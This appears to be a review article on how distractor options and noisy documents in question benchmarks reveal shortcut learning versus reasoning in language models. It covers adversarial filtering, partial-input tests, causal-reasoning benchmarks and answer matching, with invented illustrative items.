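# Distractors and noisy documents in question benchmarks: what they show about reasoning and shortcuts in language models

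## What distractors are for, and what a wrong answer can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) can do. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so each question comes with a short list of options and a key that marks the right one or ones. Others come with documents, such as news reports or encyclopedia passages, and the model has to find the answer there. A model's context is all the text it receives for one question. Researchers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

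A distractor is material in a test item, either an answer option or part of the evidence, that looks relevant or right but is not. An option distractor is a wrong answer choice, and teachers were writing them long before anyone tested a language model. Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery (2025), in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, collect the advice for examiners: a distractor should be plausible but objectively wrong, and as a rule of thumb at least 5% of students should choose it, since an option that nobody picks serves no purpose.

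An evidence distractor is a document, passage or sentence in the context that does not help to answer the question. A gold passage, by contrast, contains evidence needed for the correct answer. Usage varies a little, and *RIVO* (2026), a work on AI agents that search large document collections, uses "gold" only for documents with enough information to derive or check the final answer directly.

Some evidence distractors are easy to dismiss, such as a soup recipe in a question about floods. A hard negative is a distractor that closely resembles the question in topic or wording. To find hard negatives for *RIVO*, the researchers used a language model to break each question into simpler sub-queries, searched for each one, and kept the high-ranking documents that did not support the answer. A document found this way typically fits one clue in the question but not the others. *Lost in the Noise*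 (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests random documents and hard negatives separately, and later sections will show why this distinction is useful.

### Shortcuts

Benchmark builders add distractors and noisy documents because models can take shortcuts, which are ways to the right answer that bypass the ability the item should test. The term's present use comes largely from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern but guessed at random on pictures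 that broke it, because it had learned location instead of shape. The first set of test pictures could not have revealed this, since rules based on shape, location or even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all give the same answers on those pictures.

Reading tests have the same weakness. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a geology question that asks what helps to determine whether a fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. One sentence in the passage repeats nearly all of those words right beside the answer, "the key bed", so a program can answer correctly by matching words alone.

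A good distractor makes such rules produce different answers. When the words that match the question appear beside a wrong answer, a model that matches words will choose differently from one that reads the text.

"Reasoning" here means using the relevant evidence as the question requires, so that the answer changes when that evidence changes and stays the same when only irrelevant text does. Ho and colleagues similarly sort altered test items by whether the edit should change the answer. This definition of reasoning concerns behaviour, so a model can satisfy it by means quite unlike a person's. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, defend this choice with the example of addition. They argue that a network can add if it has learned a general method, even one unlike a human's, but not if it relies on a giant table of memorised sums, because it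 would fail on any sum missing from the table.

### One flood, four options

Several of the tests in later sections depend on the difference between a direct cause, which triggers the target event, and a background condition, a consequence or a merely related event. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a flood in *SemEval-2026 Task 12*, a shared task on finding the direct causes of news events. Prolonged heavy rain is the direct cause of the flood, and a warming climate is a background condition. The following invented item builds on their example.

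Suppose a model is asked what directly caused a river to flood the town of Marn on Tuesday night, and is given four documents. The gold passage is a weather report describing how three days of rain on the hills swelled the river until it broke its banks at Marn. The other three are a magazine feature on the region's warming over forty years, a news report from Wednesday on the evacuation, and an older news report on a flood in the town of Osk in March.

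| Option | Relation to the flood | Shortcut that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Rain fell on the hills for three days. | Direct cause | General plausibility: rain usually causes floods |
| B. The region's climate grew warmer. | Background condition | General plausibility: news about floods often mentions the climate |
| C. Officials evacuated 4,000 people on Wednesday. | Consequence | Recency: this is the latest event |
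| D. The river flooded the town of Osk in March. | Related event | Word overlap: "river", "flood" and "town" all recur |

A model that relies on word overlap or recency will choose a wrong option, so the item detects both shortcuts. It detects reliance on general plausibility only in some cases. A model that associates floods with climate change will choose B, which is wrong, but one that relies on the usual cause of floods will choose A without reading any of the documents. That correct answer doesn't show whether the model can use evidence.

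The remedy is to change the evidence. Suppose the weather report now describes dry hills and a failed gate on a dam upstream, and the gate failure replaces the warming climate as option B. B is now the right answer, and rain is a distractor. A model that reads the report will switch to B, but one that answers from habit will still choose rain. The opposite check is to add an irrelevant paragraph, such as one about Marn's rowing club, which should not change any answer.

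### Why a score falls

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly, but only 60 once distractors are added. One explanation is that the model had been relying on shortcuts, and Geirhos and colleagues give a reason to consider it first. They adapt the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for studying animals, a rule against crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut accounts for its results. Their example is an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

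The rats' performance dropped because they never had the ability, but a drop can also occur when the ability is present and something interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, how well it does on a given occasion. They call the assumption that a failure always means the competence is missing "auxiliary oversight". One of their cases is a dispute over letter puzzles. Language models did well on analogies between strings of letters, but worse when the experimenters reshuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues accepted the drop but replied that the reshuffled puzzles also require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a calculating tool.

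The required answer format can keep a model from showing an ability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test of whether a model can track another person's false belief. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, but still show this ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

Distractors add demands of this kind. Four extra documents make the context longer and the gold passage harder to find. They may also change what the task appears to be. In most exam questions, every number and sentence is there for a reason, so a model that tries to use an irrelevant fact is following a convention that usually works.

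Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant clause to a school word problem can sharply lower a model's accuracy, and they took this as a sign of pattern matching. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced the computation inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They found that the model strips the story down to an abstract problem, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and then computes the answer. The irrelevant clause corrupts the planning step. When they amplified a small set of internal components that counteract the wrong plan, the model correctly answered about half of the problems it had failed.

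This makes it hard to maintain that Llama only matches patterns in such problems. A model whose answer changes because of an irrelevant clause has still failed to reason about that item, in the sense used here, whatever its internal mechanisms. But Qu and Gomes undermine the further claim that this failure shows the model's success on the original problem came from a shortcut.

A model's output alone seldom shows whether a wrong answer came from a shortcut or from a real attempt to solve the problem. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers added red herrings to a graduate economics exam without changing the problems or their answers. Accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points, with declines both in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in models that don't. The models still gave full explanations and answers that matched them, and if anything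 they rated the altered problems as easier. Refusals and muddled formatting therefore don't explain the drop, but either shortcuts or failed attempts could.

A wrong answer may also result from a faulty question. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. On most of them, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions, and up to 30% of the items in the reading-comprehension sets had problems. In one arithmetic item, the text states that there are 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the answer key lists 2.

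However, an error that was there from the beginning lowers the score with and without distractors, so it cannot by itself produce a drop. The dangerous flaw is one that the distractor introduces. If we added to the Marn item a document reporting that a jammed sluice gate turned the swollen river into the town, along with a matching option, a careful reader would have two defensible answers, but the key would allow only one. Benedetto and colleagues note that in classroom testing, a question is probably misleading if more students choose a distractor than the correct answer. Automatic checks give only partial protection. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, discard any supposed distractor that contains or implies the correct answer. This removes accidental help, but it would not catch a passage that makes a second answer defensible.

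### Why a score holds

If accuracy does not fall, the distractors may have been too weak. Amiraz and colleagues found a way to measure this. They give a model a question together with one irrelevant passage and instruct it to answer from the passage, or to reply that it has no answer. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, the distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

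DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(no answer | *q*, *p*)

A distractor passage counts as weak if its score is below 0.2 and hard if it is above 0.8. On questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% correctly with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 75.2% with a hard one. An experimenter who tried only weak distractors would have seen a one-point drop and might have called the model robust. Across the seven models in the study, hard distractors lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points.

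An average score can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled statements about who stands in front of whom in a line, followed by a yes-or-no question about two of the people. As distractors, they added statements about people who were not in the line. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 14.8% of the answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. The net loss was only 0.2 points, so the changes to nearly three answers in ten can be seen only by comparing results item by item. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models sampled their answers with some randomness.

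In the same task, one shortcut still works when distractors are added. The lines have up to 1,024 people, and the question is always about the two at the ends. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement naming that person is enough to answer it. Jiang and Zhai point this out, and do not treat a correct answer as proof that a model worked through the chain. A distractor can test only for shortcuts that it causes to fail, and statements about strangers do not affect this one.

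The tests in the following sections differ in which of these explanations they can rule out. Removing the question reveals shortcuts in the options, because a model cannot reason about a question it has not seen, but it does not show whether the model still uses those shortcuts when the question is present. To separate overload from misdirection, an experimenter needs a control with neutral text as long as the misleading text. Qu and Gomes built one for their word problems, using filler clauses that match the irrelevant ones in length and contain the same numbers. Neither design repairs bad items, so someone also has to read the questions after the distractors are added.

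## How wrong answers and misleading documents are made

A distractor has to attract a model that takes a shortcut and still be wrong to a careful reader. These aims conflict, because the more attractive a wrong answer is, the more likely it is that someone can defend it as right.

### Rules from classroom testing

The oldest method is to write each option by hand, following rules that examiners have worked out over decades. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) compared 31 such rules with the advice in 27 textbooks and the results of 27 research studies and reviews. According to an online copy of the list, *Haladyna (2002)*, only one option may be right, and the options should be of the same kind, have the same grammatical structure and be about equally long. Every distractor should be plausible, and writers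 should draw them from typical student errors.

Most of these rules prevent a shortcut. If the right answer in the invented item about the flood at Marn had twenty words and each distractor had six, a model could find the answer by picking the longest option. The next section covers models that exploit such patterns.

Some rules on the list for teachers, such as keeping reading to a minimum and leaving out "window dressing", conflict with what benchmark builders do. Adding three irrelevant documents to a question breaks both of these rules. The rules make sense for a chemistry exam, where slow readers shouldn't lose marks, but they don't apply when the test is meant to measure whether someone can find the evidence among other text. The rule against trick questions still applies to benchmarks, since an item that misleads careful readers doesn't measure anything useful.

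Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to check twelve popular benchmarks against a similar set of 19 classroom rules for writing questions. Questions from student exams broke far fewer rules than questions from crowdworkers or programs. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. The badly written questions may also be harder in other ways, so the writing may not explain the whole gap. Removing these questions moved some models up or down the ranking by as much as two places, more than random sampling could account for.

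### Filtering out the easy wrong answers

People who write wrong answers leave habits in them, such as favourite words or a typical length, and a model can learn to recognise these. To avoid this, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, developed adversarial filtering, in which a program generates a large pool of wrong answers and keeps those that a classifier finds hard to detect. Each SWAG question gives the start of a video caption, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and four possible endings. The right ending comes from the real caption, and the distractors come from this procedure:

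1. A language model writes 1,023 endings for each caption, and the program takes nine of them as provisional distractors.
2. The program splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. It trains a classifier on the training questions to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. On the test questions, the program looks for easy distractors. If *f* is the classifier's score for how real an ending looks, a distractor is easy when *f*(real ending) > *f*(distractor). The program replaces two easy distractors per question with unused endings that score higher.
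4. The program makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier relied mainly on style, including length, word choice and how predictable the wording was. Filtering reduced its accuracy from about 60% to near chance. But filtering cannot establish that an ending is wrong, since an ending that looks real may also be a good one. Zellers and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers compare each real ending with five generated ones. The workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely and 9% as gibberish. The researchers dropped the gibberish and any generated ending that a worker ranked best, but other endings rated likely could stay. On the finished questions, people scored 88% and the models of the time scored below 60%.

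BERT, a language model from Google, soon reached 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on the endings without the captions, and it still scored 74.8%, so it had largely learned to tell human writing from machine writing. They then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, but its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because all the wrong endings came from the same weak language model. When they used wrong endings from GPT, a stronger model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

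For the new benchmark, HellaSwag, the researchers used the stronger generator and classifier, and added longer endings for passages from how-to articles. Before human review, people scored only 60% on the questions from video captions. Over several rounds, workers flagged realistic distractors and the researchers replaced them, which raised the human score to 94%. On the finished benchmark, people scored 95.6% and the largest BERT model scored 47.3%.

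Even this review left many flaws. The judges that Balepur and colleagues used found more than one right answer in 18% of HellaSwag items, and every item broke at least two writing rules. Much of the generated text is also clumsy. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) treats nonsensical text as a direct threat to any test of common sense, especially when it appears in the prompt or the right answer.

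Filtering against one model may also be unfair to similar models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that, on two other benchmarks, the ranking of the tested models depended on which model was used for filtering. The filtered questions could be especially hard for models built on the same base as the filter. This doesn't always happen, as BERT was used to filter HellaSwag and still scored highest in the original tests.

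### Having a language model write the options

A more direct method is to ask a language model for a particular type of wrong answer, such as one that confuses a cause with its effect. This resembles the classroom advice to use typical student errors, and it means that each wrong answer points to a specific mistake. Builders can also take distractors from the source material, as the SemEval task on news events does by using other events from the same timeline.

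The most common defect in distractors written by language models is that some of them are correct. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with extra distractors written by a language model. Ten models average 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. But Balepur and colleagues found that, from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, the share of questions with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The listed answer is "zero", but the distractor "does not change" means the same thing. Models that choose this distractor lower the average accuracy without making a physics mistake.

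These percentages come from model judges that agree only moderately with human annotators, so the increases are more reliable than the exact levels. Model judges are also weak substitutes for human reviewers. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 found only 12 of 44 flaws in dental exam questions. It caught all seven duplicates but only one of 23 cases of off-topic material. Newer models may be better at finding flaws, but they struggle to repair them. When Balepur and colleagues gave three recent models a list of the flaws in each question and asked them to correct it, about two thirds of the revised questions still broke two or more rules, and more than half contained a new error.

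### Making and checking misleading documents

The simplest evidence distractor is a random document, usually one paired with another question. It almost never contains the answer, so it needs little checking, but a model can filter it out by its topic. Random documents are most useful as a control, because they lengthen the context without pointing to a particular wrong answer.

Hard negatives usually come from a search, as they did for *RIVO*. Because a search engine ranks documents by relevance, a search that finds near misses also finds gold passages that nobody has labelled. For the Marn flood, it might return a river authority's bulletin stating that precipitation upstream had exceeded the channel's capacity. A program that discards every document containing "three days of rain" would keep this bulletin. The model would then have two chances to find the answer, and the benchmark would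 overstate its robustness.

Checking the distractor documents one at a time is not enough, because together they can suggest an answer that none of them gives alone. For example, one document might report that the river rose all week because of water from the hills, and another that it had rained on the hills since Saturday. Together they nearly give the cause of the flood. Someone therefore has to try the question with all the distractors and no gold passage.

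Invented passages give a builder the most control, because a language model can write a document around any chosen wrong answer. The main danger is that the document will contradict the gold passage. For example, an invented report that a failed dam gate flooded Marn on Tuesday would contradict the weather report. Nothing in the item shows which of the two to trust, so choosing the gate isn't clear evidence of bad reasoning. A safer passage would put the gate failure in Osk in March, which keeps nearly all the same words but is compatible with the gold passage. Contradictory documents can help test which sources a model trusts, provided that the item gives some reason to prefer one source. For multi-hop questions, which require facts from two or more passages, builders can also invent a false chain that leads through two documents to a wrong answer.

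Invented passages can also be recognizable by their form. If the gold passage is a 300-word newspaper article and the distractors are 60-word paragraphs from a language model, a model can find the gold passage without understanding the question. BERT exploited a similar weakness in SWAG, but in the answer options rather than in documents. Distractors should therefore match the gold passage in length and style, and the position of the gold passage should vary.

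A human reviewer can test for most of these faults by answering each question three times. The reviewer should reach the keyed answer from the gold passage alone, find no answer in the distractors alone, and give the same answer with all the documents as with the gold passage alone. If those last two answers differ, the distractors have introduced a contradiction or a second defensible answer.

### Causal questions with traps of known type

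*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which every wrong option represents a known type of error. It has 4,145 short passages, each with three questions. A discovery question asks for the cause or effect of an event in the passage. An intervention question asks what will happen if someone now takes a new action. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if a past event had been different. Since all three questions share a passage, differences between their scores cannot come from some passages being harder to read.

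The passages come from four existing datasets in which annotators had marked causes and effects. Li and colleagues gave each cause and effect to three language models without the passage, and kept the pair only if none of the models identified a causal link. This removes the weakness of the original Marn item, which a model could answer correctly because rain usually causes floods. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then wrote the questions and four distractors for each. The distractors had to match the right answer in length and style, and Gemini had to explain why each one was wrong. Human annotators edited the results and voted on which items to keep.

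The table gives an invented example of each type for the Marn flood. The percentages show how often each type accounted for a wrong answer by Gemini 3 Flash, another Google model.

| Type of wrong option | Example | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the passage | Dry weather on the hills weakened the river banks. | 12.0% | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| Unfounded statement | A barge struck the flood wall. | 28.9% | 45.9% | 50.5% |
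| Reversed cause and effect | The flood in Marn made the river swell upstream. | 13.6% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| True but causally irrelevant fact | The river flooded the town of Osk in March. | 45.6% | 21.4% | 16.5% |

On discovery questions, being misled by true but irrelevant facts was the most common error for all three models that Li and colleagues analysed, with every prompting method they tried. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) found a similar weakness when they asked 21 models whether one statement explains another. The models often mistook related meaning for explanation. The best model reached a correlation of only 0.55 with the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small models rejected too many explanations, while larger ones accepted too many.

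Irrelevant facts account for a smaller percentage of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on harder questions because the model makes more errors overall. It gave 424 wrong answers to discovery questions, 953 to intervention questions and 1,395 to counterfactual questions, and chose an irrelevant fact in about 193, 204 and 230 of them, respectively. Its resistance to irrelevant facts hardly changed, while its choices of unfounded statements rose from about 120 to about 700. The errors of the stronger Gemini 3 Pro were more evenly split on intervention questions, where unfounded statements and irrelevant facts each made up just over a third.

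Overall accuracy fell in the same order. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.5% of discovery questions correctly, 81.9% of intervention questions and 73.1% of counterfactual questions. Five students who answered a sample of 100 items scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%.

To test whether models use the passage at all, Li and colleagues blocked the direct flow of information from the relevant sentences to the answer options in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Accuracy dropped from 82.7% to 57.9% on discovery questions but barely changed on the other two kinds. For those, the model was apparently relying on the question and its general knowledge.

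In another experiment, repeating the relevant sentences in the prompt raised the accuracy of three small models by 0.4 to 2.6 points, depending on the model and the kind of question. The models chose fewer unfounded statements and irrelevant facts, but reversed causes drew more wrong answers. On a sample of 500 intervention questions, Qwen3-4B chose them 35 times instead of 22. A reversed option contains the same events as the evidence, so a model that matches words is more likely to choose it when the evidence stands out.

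Some of METER's answer keys are doubtful. One sample passage says that Aimery, the ruler of Cyprus, may have taken the title of king around April or May 1196, because the Pope already called him king in a letter that December. Here "because" introduces a historian's evidence for the date. The discovery question asks why Aimery took the title that spring, and the key gives the Pope's letter as the answer, although a letter from December cannot have caused something earlier that year. The option labelled as a reversal, that Aimery's new title led the Pope to call him king, has the two events in the right order.

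The intervention question on the same passage asks what will happen if the Pope makes the new Catholic bishops share their income with the Greek Orthodox bishops. The answer marked correct is that the Catholics will use the payments to press the Orthodox into accepting their authority, while a popular revolt is marked "unfounded". The passage supports neither prediction, so a model that chooses the revolt has only made a different guess. The students' high scores suggest that most items are better than this one, but part of the rise in "unfounded" errors may come from items where the passage doesn't support the marked answer either.

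### Noise added to a known causal graph

Xu and Fu (2026) built *NoisyCausal* from causal graphs rather than from text. For each item, a program draws a graph of three to seven variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and sets rules that determine each variable from its causes. It then turns the graph into a story with a question, calculates the answer, and adds one or more of six kinds of noise. The benchmark has 10,617 questions and keeps both a clean and a noisy version of each item.

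Their sample story concerns a disease that infects 10% of people. Of those infected, 70% take medicine. Of people who take it, 90% recover within three days, against 40% of those who don't. The question is what share of the population is still infected. The answer adds the treated people who did not recover to the untreated people who did not recover:

0.1 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.025

GPT-4 answered 62.8% of the benchmark's clean questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy under each kind of noise and the change Xu and Fu make to the sample story. The last column applies only to that story.

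| Noise | Change to the sample story | Accuracy | Loss (points) | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered value | Recovery with medicine falls from 90% to 80% | 60.4% | 2.4 | Yes, to 0.032 |
| Missing value | The share of infected people who take medicine disappears | 59.8% | 3.0 | Yes, no single answer remains |
| Irrelevant fact | A remark that people in sunny areas recover faster | 56.3% | 6.5 | No |
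| Confounding variable | Strong immune systems speed recovery and make people less likely to take medicine | 54.0% | 8.8 | No |
| Swapped cause and effect | A remark that people who recover are more likely to have taken medicine | 50.1% | 12.7 | No |
| Altered question | A question about uninfected people who take medicine | 48.5% | 14.3 | Yes, it is a different question |

Xu and Fu take the right answers from the clean version of each item, so the losses do not all mean the same thing. With the altered value, the calculation gives 0.1 × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.032. A model that reads the text and calculates correctly would be marked wrong, while one that somehow ignored the new number would be marked right. With the missing value, the answer could be anything from 0.01 to 0.06, so the best response is that the text does not settle the question.

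Adding an irrelevant fact is the cleanest test of distraction because it leaves everything needed for the answer in place. In a further experiment, Xu and Fu added false popular beliefs, such as a remark that many people think the medicine causes infection, to 1,000 clean items without changing any numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 6.1 points, almost as much as with irrelevant facts.

They also tried a remedy in which a language model lists the variables, draws a causal graph from the text, and then uses the graph to answer. Accuracy on clean questions rose to 80.7%. But irrelevant facts still lowered the method's accuracy by 6.1 points, nearly as much as they lowered GPT-4's without it, so the method improved reasoning in general more than resistance to distraction. False beliefs lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points. GPT-4, the strongest model in the main comparison, dates from 2023,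 so the size of these losses may not carry over to current models.

### Recent news and the problem of memory

A model can also answer a causal question from memory if its training data included the event or the benchmark. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with a benchmark called CausalProbe. Its questions come from BBC and Guardian articles published from January to April 2024, after the training data of the four tested models ended. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions and answer options. For the hard version, it summarised an article, extracted real causes and effects from the summary, and invented false cause-and-effect pairs as distractors.

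Models scored much lower on CausalProbe than on older benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, scored 99.1% on COPA, a causal benchmark from 2011, but 75.8% on the easy version of CausalProbe and 69.2% on the hard one. LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from Meta, scored 75.2%, 61.6% and 56.5% on the same three tests. Chi and colleagues conclude that models mainly retrieve causal knowledge from their training data and do not perform genuine causal reasoning.

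The age of the text is not the only difference between the benchmarks, though. COPA has two options per question, so guessing gives 50%. CausalProbe appears to have four, which would give 25%. The usual correction for guessing is:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

After this correction, LLaMA 2 scores 0.50 on COPA and 0.49 on the easy version of CausalProbe, so its apparent drop almost disappears. Claude 3 Opus still falls from 0.98 to 0.68. CausalProbe was clearly harder for it, but the cause could be the longer text, better distractors or faulty items from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Isolating the effect of memory would require running the same procedure on old articles and comparing the results.

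Chi and colleagues also looked for signs that LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 had memorized the text. A model should assign very low probability to fewer words in a passage it saw in training. By this measure, CausalProbe looked more familiar than COPA, although Chi and colleagues present the result as evidence that CausalProbe is new to the models. The publication dates are stronger evidence, but the training data could still include similar events. The models also did markedly better with background from the article than with the question alone, so they did use the background.

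### What exact diagnosis costs

Generated items let researchers identify errors far more precisely than most real documents do. METER's options show which mistake a model made, and NoisyCausal's paired versions show which change led to it. But the items can contain patterns typical of the model that generated them. A model may learn to recognise how Gemini phrases a false cause, or do well because its own output has similar patterns. METER's scores do not settle whether this happens. When the prompt contains no example questions, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 score within about a point of each other at every level. With examples, Gemini 3 Pro leads by 3.5 points on counterfactual questions, which could be due to shared patterns or to its being a stronger model. Instructions to match the style of the right answer cannot guarantee that the options contain no clues to the answer, which only a test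 on the finished options can show.

Generated items are also less like the documents people ask models about. METER's passages average 229 tokens, and its quality checks removed over 90% of the original cause-and-effect pairs, including those that the filter models could link without a passage. Many everyday causes and effects can be linked that way. NoisyCausal's stories consist largely of percentages, with the noise in a separate sentence. Xu and Fu offer some evidence that skills learned from generated items carry over. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on NoisyCausal, and its accuracy on causal questions written by people rose from 44.2% to 49.3%. They did not compare it with a model trained on ordinary questions, so some of the gain could come from practice at answering questions of any kind.

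## Tests that take away the question

A partial-input test withholds part of an item and checks whether a model still answers correctly. The most common version for multiple-choice benchmarks hides the question and shows only the options. Choices-only accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right this way. Zellers and colleagues ran such a test by giving BERT the HellaSwag endings without the captions.

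If test items can't be answered without their questions, a model that sees only the four options has to guess, and should score about 25%. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed twelve models only the options of 1,000 questions from ARC, a set of school science questions. All twelve scored well above chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7%.

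### Allowing for guesses

Guessing gets 25% of questions right with four options but only 10% with ten, so raw scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. The correction for guessing in the previous section makes them comparable, with chance set at 1/*k* for items with *k* options. A corrected score of 0 is equal to guessing, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's corrected score on ARC is (0.557 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.41. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, a classifier reached 51% without seeing the question or the image. Its corrected score is (0.51 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.46, which is higher than GPT-5's even though its raw score is lower.

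The correction assumes that a model always answers some questions correctly and picks at random on the rest. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark on training machine-learning models, uses the same assumption to predict accuracy. If a model always answers a share *s* of the questions correctly, its expected accuracy with *k* options is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. This formula closely fitted the scores of four models as the number of options rose to ten.

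The assumption fails when a model can rule out some of the wrong options but not all of them. Suppose it can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two. It will score 50%, which the formula converts to 0.33, even though it can't answer any item with certainty. GPT-5's 0.41 therefore measures how much the options helped, and does not mean it worked out 41% of the answers.

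### What a classifier can learn from the options

The MMMU-Pro result comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested it on items not used in training. The table adds the correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Corrected score |
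|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |

Some of the cues are obvious once pointed out. One MMLU-Pro item asks which cell components bacteria lack, and the right option lists six components while most of the others list three. Another asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine options are in joules per kelvin, and the tenth, which is correct, is "0" with no unit. Choosing the odd one out gives the right answer, but when Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, tried to solve the problem, it calculated the change for the gas alone and wrongly chose the nearest number.

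The trained classifier scores higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, which is surprising because GoldenSwag's builders selected it from HellaSwag to remove flawed items and reduce this problem. Models that are given the options in a prompt, rather than trained on them, do score lower on GoldenSwag. One possible reason for the classifier's higher score is that the cleaning removed most of the items with several defensible answers, which makes the benchmark fairer but also makes the right ending easier to distinguish from the wrong ones.

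When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the MMLU-Pro options, it scored 41% with training on them and 23% without. The table therefore shows how much information the options contain, which may be more than a model without such training would use. The classifier could also have learned something other than style, such as which endings describe events that make no sense.

Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse. The corrected score was 0.19 for MMLU and 0.34 for MMLU-Pro, which added model-written distractors to MMLU. The classifier's raw accuracy was 39% on MMLU and 61% on an imitation of it in which a model wrote the questions and all the options. The benchmarks also differ in their questions, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of model-written options.

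Writers could give away the right answer in at least two ways. If a person writes the right answer and a model writes the distractors, their styles may differ, as in HellaSwag. Even a single writer may take more care over the right answer. The first distractors for *SUREON* (2026), a benchmark on videos of surgery, were shorter than the right answers. In a partial-input test with the question and options but no video, models scored at least 57.7%, against 25% for guessing. The builders also tried taking distractors from the right answers to other questions of the same type. This made the options harder for a trained model to exploit, presumably because every option now came from the same source, but untrained models could still exploit them.

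### Taking away the options instead

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, which uses no answer options. The model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as a reference answer. This is usually much easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

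The first test of the method used difficult competition mathematics, where a program can check free-form answers reliably. Scott's π measured agreement with the program, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which is several hundred times larger, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Multiple-choice results had an agreement of 0.26, mostly because the model under test often chose the right option on problems it could not solve without seeing the options.

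For questions with answers in words, the researchers graded about 800 responses by hand from each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate science questions). The better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Switching to free-form answers changed the ranking of several models and lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by more than 20%.

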